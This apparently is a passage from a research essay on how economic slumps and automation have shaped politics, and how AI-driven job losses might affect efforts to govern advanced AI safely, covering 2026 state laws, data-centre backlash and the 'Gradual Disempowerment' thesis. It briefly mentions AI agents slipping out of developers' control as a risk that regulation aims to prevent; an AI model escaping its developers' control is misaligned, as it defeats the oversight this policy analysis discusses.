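| Romania | 1.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungary | 3.8 | 22.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

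Across elections in 28 countries, de Bromhead and colleagues found that three years of poor growth increased the fascist vote, but one bad year made little difference. Among countries that had not been democracies before 1914, a slowdown as severe as Germany's was associated with a fascist vote 7.8 percentage points higher, if fascists already had some support. The German far right gained about 40 points, or 19 if two other nationalist parties are counted as far right from the start. On these estimates, falling output explains between a fifth and two-fifths of that gain.

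The fascist vote rose only slightly after 1929, by less than 1.5 percentage points, in countries where democracy dated from before 1914. Fascists gained more in countries that had lost the First World War. In countries where fascists already had seats in parliament, they gained 7.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 elsewhere.

Economic growth had no clear effect on the communist vote, although communists might have been expected to gain from a crisis of capitalism. De Bromhead and colleagues attribute this partly to tactics. From 1928 the international communist movement told its parties to treat social democrats as the main enemy, which ruled out alliances, while fascists promised immediate economic action.

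Many interwar slumps came with banking crises, so this evidence can't show that years of lost output would have had the same effect without a banking crisis. Extremism may also have deepened the slumps by scaring off investors. De Bromhead and colleagues checked for this by using growth from a year earlier, and the link between weak growth and extremism remained.

### Austerity and the Nazi vote

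Chancellor Heinrich Brüning made Germany's slump more painful between 1930 and 1932 when he cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these measures helped the Nazis, using four elections in about 100 cities and 1,024 districts.

Cities with the biggest budget cuts might simply have had the worst slumps. To separate the two effects, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the fact that some cities had relied more than others on money from the national government in 1929. When Brüning cut that money, those cities had to make bigger cuts, whatever their voters thought. The researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets.

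Harsher austerity went with more Nazi votes in both tests. An increase in austerity of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differed) went with a Nazi vote that was higher by a quarter to a half of its own standard deviation. If the Nazi vote's standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the increase would be 2.5 to 5 points. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest link to Nazi voting. Death rates were also higher where health spending fell more, and these higher death rates account for part of the link.

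These comparisons explain why the Nazis gained more support in some places than in others. They can't show how the party would have done if Brüning had spent more, because every district suffered some austerity. He may not have had much choice, since German governments could not borrow abroad after 1930.

In Weimar Germany, unemployed workers were more likely to vote Communist than Nazi. Tax rises helped the Nazis more in districts with many civil servants and self-employed people, who still had something to lose. District totals don't show how individuals voted, but they suggest that fear of becoming poorer mattered as much as poverty.

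### The New Deal and the Swedish bargain

Roosevelt's New Deal gave public jobs to millions of people, insured bank deposits, protected unions and created state pensions. Voters rewarded the Democrats for it. In *Did the New Deal Solidify the 1932 Democratic Realignment?* (2013), Kantor, Fishback and Wallis estimate that a county with average relief and public-works spending of $277 a person moved 2 to 2.5 points towards the Democrats in the long run. In *New Deal, New Patriots* (2023), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that places that received more New Deal money later bought more war bonds and sent more volunteers to the Second World War.

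American democracy in the 1930s had serious defects that the New Deal left in place. Southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting, and the new pensions excluded farm and domestic workers, many of whom were Black. Two demagogues, Senator Huey Long and the radio priest Charles Coughlin, each had millions of followers. But the main opposition to Roosevelt worked through elections, Congress and the courts.

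Sweden looked less stable at the start. In May 1931 soldiers shot and killed five people during a labour protest in Ådalen. The Social Democrats won the 1932 election without a majority, and the next year they made a deal with the Farmers' League. Farmers got higher food prices, and in return their party accepted public works that paid normal wages. The Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about 42 percent in 1932 to 46 percent in 1936.

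The bargain probably did more for Swedish politics than for the Swedish economy. The public works were fairly small, and Sweden had already left the gold standard in 1931, which helped its exports recover. But the deal allied unemployed workers with indebted farmers, both hurt by the slump, whereas in Germany many farmers voted Nazi.

Neither case proves that good policy stopped fascism, because fascists had no seats in either parliament when the slump began. But the American case shows that an old democracy can keep its constitution intact through a slump deeper than Germany's.

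### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Automation can cause unrest without a national slump. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of English farm labourers' winter income in the early nineteenth century. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. From August 1830, labourers broke machines, burned barns and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents known as the Captain Swing riots.

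In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched old newspapers and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one. This difference doesn't prove the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry.

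Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes without clay, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, clay made no difference to unrest. This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, unless wheat-growing parishes had some other grievance that happened to cause unrest in 1830.

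Taken literally, the soil comparison implies that each threshing machine caused about 6.5 riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. Much of the excess is probably due to machines missing from the records. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements mentioning one. If the records include about one machine in nine, the true figure would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

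The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong near factory towns as elsewhere. Caprettini and Voth think this is because labourers there could leave for other work instead of rioting. They also found a stronger link where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one because they don't use the soil test.

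The government sent in the army, and courts passed 252 death sentences. But Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farms in riot areas were slower to adopt new technology for decades afterwards, but the published article's conclusions don't include this claim.

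### Robots and the radical right

Modern voters have mostly expressed this kind of anger by voting. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in American areas more exposed to industrial robots, even after they accounted for imports and offshoring. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before the election.

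The second claim is much weaker than it sounds. Clinton lost each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided them. David Autor and colleagues calculated that slower growth in Chinese imports would also have given her all three. Both results can be right without either cause being the main reason Trump won.

The area comparison also can't easily separate the effect of robots from everything else that happened in Midwestern car towns, because American robots are concentrated in a few industries, especially cars. And it can't show whether the people who lost work were the ones who changed their vote.

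*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, uses surveys of individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job can be a misleading guide to their exposure to robots, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look unexposed. The researchers therefore estimated what job each person would probably have held before robots spread, and combined this with how easy that job was to automate and how quickly the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even when the researchers accounted for globalisation and attitudes to immigration.

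This method has its own weakness, because it predicts people's jobs from traits such as education, which also affect how they vote. The estimate therefore relies on differences in how fast countries adopted robots, and those countries differed in many other ways.

Technology also makes some voters more content. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 as their industries bought more computers. Moderately and highly educated workers gained, and they became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. If AI replaced many of these workers, a group that has helped keep politics stable would become discontented.

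### What do threatened workers want?

Losing a job increases people's support for the welfare state, at least for a while. Yotam Margalit surveyed the same Americans several times between 2007 and 2011 for *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013). Those who lost work, especially Republicans, became much more favourable to welfare spending, but most of the change disappeared once they found new jobs.

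Limits on machines are popular when pollsters ask about them directly. A 2017 version of Frey and colleagues' paper cites a Pew survey in which 85 percent of Americans favoured restricting machines to dangerous jobs. It also cites a 2014 poll in which 37 percent of unemployed people who were able to work named automation as a main reason they were out of work. But people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and few politicians have won office by promising to restrict machines.

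People often want protection from foreign competition even when machines cause the job losses. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik told Americans about factory layoffs and varied the stated cause. When the cause was new technology, more people wanted limits on imports. Support for compensating the workers rose only when the cause was bad management.

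Better information doesn't seem to change this. In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration stayed the same. In March 2024 Zhang and Anil Menon surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that experts expected transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about jobs but didn't increase support for retraining or a basic income. People who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may react more strongly than people given a forecast.

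Fear of AI may reduce people's trust in democracy more than it leads them to make political demands. In research published in 2026, Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that, among more than 37,000 people surveyed in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy. In their experiments in Britain and the United States, people who read that AI would replace workers expressed less trust in democracy and less interest in helping to shape the technology. The experiments measured reactions straight after people read the text, so they can't show whether the distrust lasts.

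Mass unemployment can lead the people it hurts most to withdraw from politics, while frightening their neighbours into voting differently. In 1931 and 1932, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found this kind of resignation in Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large employer had closed. Villagers walked more slowly, borrowed half as many library books and dropped out of political clubs.

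### What decides the direction?

Threshing machines took away farm labourers' winter wages within a few years. The machines stood in plain view in farmers' barns, so labourers knew what had replaced them and who owned it. When software lets a company hire fewer accountants, the cause is much harder to see, so politicians have more freedom to choose whom to blame. They could blame AI companies, but also immigrants, foreign call centres or the government.

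Speed matters partly because sudden job losses send workers looking for new jobs all at once, without the time that many handloom weavers had to see out their careers. Duration matters too, because only slumps that lasted about three years or more reliably helped fascist parties.

Income support seems to help. Voth told the American Economic Association that countries should welcome productive technology but make sure that "people don't lose out too much". The evidence from the German cuts and the New Deal is consistent with that advice. But money may not be enough if it doesn't replace the standing that came with a job. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer followed workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and found that support for right-wing populists came from a sense of losing ground to others, not from becoming poor.

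### Would displaced professionals behave differently?

Hardly any of this evidence is about lawyers, programmers or managers, because earlier machines rarely replaced them. The closest comparison is with the German civil servants and shopkeepers. Their case suggests that people with savings and status can turn to extremists when they expect to lose both, but those Germans lived in a young democracy that had just lost a war.

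Graduates in most rich countries are less hostile to immigration than other voters and less likely to support the radical right, so professionals who lose work to AI may be more likely to blame AI companies or employers. Graduates also vote more often, know more journalists and officials, and find it easier to organise. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, but most office workers have no union that could do the same.

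Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would tend to have less influence over presidential elections than laid-off factory workers, because of where they live. Factory closures hit small cities in closely fought states such as Michigan and Wisconsin. American office work is concentrated in and around big cities, many of them in states where one party nearly always wins, such as California.

If Kurer is right, AI could also change professionals' politics before many of them are out of work. A junior lawyer whose firm has stopped hiring still has a salary, but can already see that promotions are disappearing. That change wouldn't appear in unemployment figures, but it might still affect election results.

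## Would economic disruption make advanced AI easier or harder to govern safely?

Governing advanced AI safely means preventing disasters, such as a model helping terrorists make a biological weapon or AI agents slipping out of their developers' control. A government that wants to do this has five main tasks:

- test models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release
- make companies disclose what they know about the risks
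- investigate incidents
- stop the release of a model that is too dangerous
- agree rules with other states, because a company abroad could build a model that one country has blocked

None of these five tasks would save many jobs, and a government could prevent a slump with wage subsidies and still not know what the next model can do. Economic disruption makes advanced AI easier to govern safely only if some of the anger it causes turns into support for these tasks, and if governments keep the money, staff and freedom to carry them out.

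### Laws made in a crisis

Anger at an industry can help legislators overrule it. More than 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and Senate hearings in early 1933 revealed that the head of National City Bank had avoided paying income tax. That June, Congress insured bank deposits and made banks give up most of their securities business. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934.

Members of Congress had proposed about 150 schemes to protect depositors since 1886, without success. The crisis finally got the idea past its opponents, who at first included Roosevelt.

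The ban on dealing in securities is harder to defend. The economic historian Eugene White found in 1986 that national banks with securities businesses had been less likely to fail than other national banks, though many people blamed the slump on bankers who had sold them bad investments. Congress did little about the thousands of small banks that depended on a single town or crop.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, is closer to what AI safety needs. Regulators test whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession, the banks file plans for their own failure, and the government can take over a failing financial firm. But as public anger faded, Congress weakened the rules, in 2018 exempting many mid-sized banks from the strictest requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets.

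Both laws dealt mainly with harm that people had already suffered. Congress could take much longer to act on a danger that few people had experienced, even in the Depression. Roosevelt's officials proposed stricter control of medicines in 1933. Over the next few years Congress passed major laws on banks, shares, unions and pensions, but it didn't pass the medicines law until 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, had killed more than 100 people. The law required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

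Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959 because he thought their prices were too high. His bill was struggling until July 1962, when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and dropped most of Kefauver's plans to lower prices. Kefauver's campaign against high prices had produced the hearings and the draft law, but the thalidomide scandal shaped what the final law contained.

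Anger about AI layoffs could play the same part as Kefauver's complaint about prices, making legislators willing to confront AI companies and question their executives under oath. But the most likely results are taxes, benefits and limits on layoffs, unless someone has already drafted rules on testing models or an accident draws attention to the danger.

### Do job fears crowd out other fears?

The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in 2010 that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". They also became less likely to tell pollsters that global warming was happening. If people treat the risk of an AI catastrophe the same way, a slump could make them pay less attention to it.

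Later evidence is mixed. Researchers who surveyed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 found little sign that people cared less about climate policy when their own finances or their local economy got worse. Changing messages from politicians seemed to matter more. But Beiser-Mcgrath, in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, found that British people gave climate change a lower priority in June 2020 than in November 2019. The size of the drop depended partly on what had happened to their jobs and how much they worried about the cost of living. Severe economic distress may therefore reduce concern about climate change even if milder downturns don't, though the pandemic could also have distracted people who lost no money.

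Other research from the pandemic suggests that a new threat takes attention away from old ones without making people less worried about them. This loss of attention could still delay new laws, because legislators have limited time. In July 2010, when American unemployment was above 9 percent, President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation. The next day, Democratic leaders in the Senate gave up on a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which the House had passed a year earlier. The slump was only one reason, since senators from coal states would probably have opposed the bill anyway.

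Fear of job losses is less of an obstacle to AI safety policy than to climate policy. Cutting emissions can eliminate jobs in mines and power stations, while testing AI models eliminates hardly any. The companies that people expect to take their jobs are also the ones whose models might be dangerous, so voters can oppose both threats at once.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. The experiments didn't test whether losing a job makes people care less about catastrophe.

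### Growth, rivalry and budgets

Governments may avoid restraining an industry that is sustaining the economy. AI investment and share prices were supporting American demand in late 2026, so a government that blocked an important model would risk an investment crash. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (August 2026) warned that pauses in data-centre construction could threaten AI investment and stock-market gains.

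Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 seeking to stop states from imposing their own limits on AI. The day before, he had told technology executives that his administration was "committed to total dominance in technology".

Even so, governments have sometimes been willing to put AI investment at risk. Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. Texas governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the global centre for Google's AI data centres. In August he paused construction of new ones, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. But the economy was growing at the time. Restraining AI companies would be harder in a recession if their building projects were among the few sources of new work.

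An automation slump and an investment crash would affect AI governance differently. In an automation slump, AI companies could still be growing, which would make them more important to the government as the rest of the economy shrank. After an investment crash, they would be short of money, so they might cut their safety research or release models too early to bring in revenue. But they would also train fewer large models, which would give regulators time to catch up.

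Slumps can make states less willing to cooperate. The United States raised tariffs in 1930, other countries retaliated, and a conference in London in 1933 failed to agree on how to stabilise currencies. After 2008 the major economies cooperated more and agreed on tougher rules for bank capital, partly because one country's failing banks had hurt all the others.

A weak economy can encourage rivals to limit an expensive arms race. The cost of the Soviet military was one reason Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles. Unlike those missiles, AI promises economic growth as well as weapons, so a government in a slump has more reason to race ahead. The Week's *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* reports that some Republican candidates stayed firmly in favour of AI because they feared losing to China.

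China's government may be worried about jobs too. In July 2026 it declined to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). If both governments came to fear mass layoffs, they might want companies to adopt AI more slowly. But they wouldn't necessarily agree to limit the most dangerous models, which could be military ones that replace hardly any workers.

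**Budgets.** A slump reduces tax revenue, so it could shrink state capacity (a government's ability to raise money, make rules and enforce them) just when it is most needed. Testing models costs little compared with unemployment benefits, so a government could easily keep paying for it, but even inexpensive agencies can be denied funding they request. After Dodd-Frank gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission a huge new market to supervise, the White House asked for $308 million for the agency for 2012, and Congress provided $205 million.

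Most American bank regulators avoid this problem because they are funded by fees from banks or by their own earnings. Large AI developers could pay for testing in the same way, though an agency that depends on a handful of companies may hesitate to upset them. A slump in the technology industry would also make it easier for governments to hire people who understand the models.

### If states no longer need workers

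So far this section has assumed that governments still want to protect their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken their reasons for doing so, even if no AI system ever rebels:

1. Governments serve people partly because people vote.
2. They also serve people because they need them. Workers pay taxes, officials use their own judgement, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
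3. AI could do the work of all these people, and states that held back would fall behind their rivals.
4. People would go on voting, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. It could also use AI to spot protests and stop them early.
5. The companies that gained from this would spend some of their money on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

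A government in this position would have little reason to protect the public from dangerous AI, and it would depend on the companies it was supposed to regulate. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, from an extreme one, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparison with countries that depend on oil or mineral revenue. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that gets its money from oil gains little by building schools. They expect governments that depend on AI profits to neglect their people for the same reason, and think the effect could be stronger because AI won't run out.

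### What oil states show

Oil has led to very different results in different countries. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each came to earn a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

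Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. But Drago and Laine argue that these rulers can stop sharing once the threat has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolts much easier to defeat.

Researchers disagree about whether oil damages democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that this comparison could be misleading, because countries that found oil may have been badly governed already. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country less democratic.

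In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross argued that oil began to weaken democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, oil money does this harm when it goes to the government. The profits from AI go mostly to private companies, so the more immediate danger in the United States is probably that those companies will buy political influence.

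Norway is the usual counter-example. About 30 percent of its government's revenue comes from oil, yet it remains one of the world's most successful democracies. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept the example but point out that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

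This is encouraging for countries such as the United States, but it tests only part of the argument. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, so the state still needs them. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could be as wealthy as Norway's without depending on its workers.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may be a better comparison, because foreigners do most of the work there. Citizens are a small minority, and many have comfortable government jobs that the economy could manage without. Their rulers treat them generously but give them little say in government. The foreign workers have far fewer rights, even though the economy needs them. Doing necessary work is therefore not enough to give people political power, and people can live well without doing it. But the citizens' comfort depends on their rulers, much as in the mild outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

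### How soon could this happen?

The American federal government still gets most of its tax revenue from labour, so it is far from being funded mainly by AI. Under the earlier hypothetical tax rates, owners would pay 29 percent of all tax when the labour share is 60 percent, 31 percent when it is 57 percent, and 92 percent when it is 5 percent. A loss of wages large enough to cause a slump could therefore leave the government almost as dependent on taxes from workers as before.

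In a slump caused by weak demand, owners also have a selfish reason to help workers, because firms need customers. Under Kalecki's equation, government deficits raise total profits, so business might support payments to the unemployed. That reason disappears if the labour share falls while the economy stays at full employment, with companies selling to one another and to the rich. Drago and Laine expect the economy to move in that direction, with land, energy and computing power holding their value while businesses that serve ordinary people gradually disappear. A lasting shift of income away from workers could therefore harm democracy more than a slump would, even though it would cause less alarm.

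*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A deep slump or an investment crash could interrupt that progress for years.

Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, mainly because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on working people, many of whom expect to be pensioners one day. Still, the example suggests that votes can protect people long after employers stop needing them.

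Both papers also raise problems with the usual remedies. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can no longer exert pressure by going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state to correct the economy makes society more dependent on the state, which AI may also be weakening. Stopping dangerous releases carries a similar risk, because a government that can block any model could also keep the strongest ones for itself.

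Drago and Laine would instead reduce the danger by strengthening defences against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. They would also spread AI widely and make institutions more democratic. But if a model were too dangerous for any available defence, a government would still need some way to stop its release.

### What do people fear most?

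More Americans seem to worry about AI taking jobs than about AI causing a catastrophe. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll that summer, a large minority, 43 percent, were concerned that it might end the human race. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Hoes and Gilardi also found that people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

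AI safety rules are popular regardless of which AI risk people fear most. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed the technology down. But supporting a rule in a survey is easy, and few voters have ever named AI safety as the issue that decided their vote.

Experts have warned about each danger separately. In 2023 Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, along with the heads of several AI companies, signed a statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI but did not mention jobs.

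In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and listed large-scale job losses as a risk (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). The signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026). Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

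The four-sentence letter proposes no particular law. The signatories ask for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. A government could satisfy them with better research and a tax reform, without testing any AI models. Bengio signed this letter too, so at least one prominent campaigner for AI safety sees the two causes as compatible.

Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. beSpacific reports that when The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists, half expected no net change, five expected a loss and three expected a gain. The signatories of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) may still have been right to call for preparation. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers, described the uncertainty there as "driving in the fog".

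### The data-centre election

Opposition to AI in the November 2026 midterm elections was mostly opposition to data centres. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* tracks how quickly voters turned against building them across the country.

| Percent of voters | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 65 | 45 | 36 |
| Oppose | 14 | 42 | 53 |

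In an experiment within the April survey, some people read that data centres power technologies such as AI, while others read only that they store and process data. Support was 35 percent in the first group and 37 percent in the second. The small difference suggests that most opponents either already had AI in mind or objected to something else about the buildings.

Opponents' stated reasons concern the data centres themselves. In a Gallup poll reported in McDowell News' *Data center politics*, half of opponents mentioned effects on resources, the most common reason. Brookings lists concerns about electricity rates, water use and job creation. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) finds that many people care most about how a data centre would affect life in their community. Some of these fears are economic, but they concern bills and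 local jobs rather than AI replacing office workers or escaping control.

Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not their most important issue, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

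It is hard to know how many seats the issue decided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were "boosters". That is less striking if most House Republicans were boosters, and the election was bad for Republicans generally.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. One such group, Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president and technology investors fund, had raised $140 million, according to Axios figures that techyes reposted. A rival group that supports safeguards had $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Candidates have learned that they can oppose AI companies and win, which could make them more willing to support safety laws.

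Pausing data centre construction does little for safety directly. It might delay the training of larger models, but companies can keep training and releasing models in their existing data centres and build new ones abroad, where American officials would have less power to inspect them. Before granting a building permit, a state could, for example, require proof that outside experts had tested the company's models, but complaints about water and power give it no particular reason to do so.

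### Who made the rules, and why?

The state laws on advanced AI came mainly from concern about safety. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Two weeks later, Newsom vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software in firing and disciplining workers. If fear about jobs had been driving California's policy, he would have had more reason to sign the second bill than the first.

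New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. According to The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Since March 2025, New York has also asked firms that report mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason, but none did in the first few months.

California and New York passed their laws before opponents of data centres outnumbered supporters. Illinois acted afterwards, in July 2026, and went further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, its SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The backlash may have made legislators bolder, or they may have just built on the two earlier laws.

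The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that officials have created a licensing system in practice, because the government made Anthropic withdraw models that month and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. Export controls are a national-security tool, so security was probably the main concern. The Information reported that the administration has refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it was.

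In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The timing suggests that the accord also had an electoral motive, since it was signed five weeks before the elections. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) had already described the president defending the industry, and The Week reported in August that the administration was trying to calm public concerns about data centres before people voted.

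| Measure | What it does | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports | Safety |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Safety, perhaps with help from the backlash |
| June executive order | Voluntary early access to models for the government | Probably national security |
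| September accord | Voluntary safety teams and outside auditors | Safety, and perhaps the coming election |
| "We Must Act Now" | Calls for research and new policies | Economic fear |
| State pauses on data centres | Stop new construction for a time | Resources, bills and local life |

Economic fear has so far led to a letter and contributed to the pauses on construction, while concern about safety and security has led to nearly all the rules on models. Those rules mostly cover disclosure. Officials forced a company to withdraw a model only once in this record, using a power designed for controlling exports. None of these measures is an agreement with another country.

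The midterms may not change this quickly. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress held similar average views on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed only on data centres. The new Democratic majority therefore has a clear reason to act on data centre construction, but it has much less guidance from the election about testing models or stopping a dangerous release.
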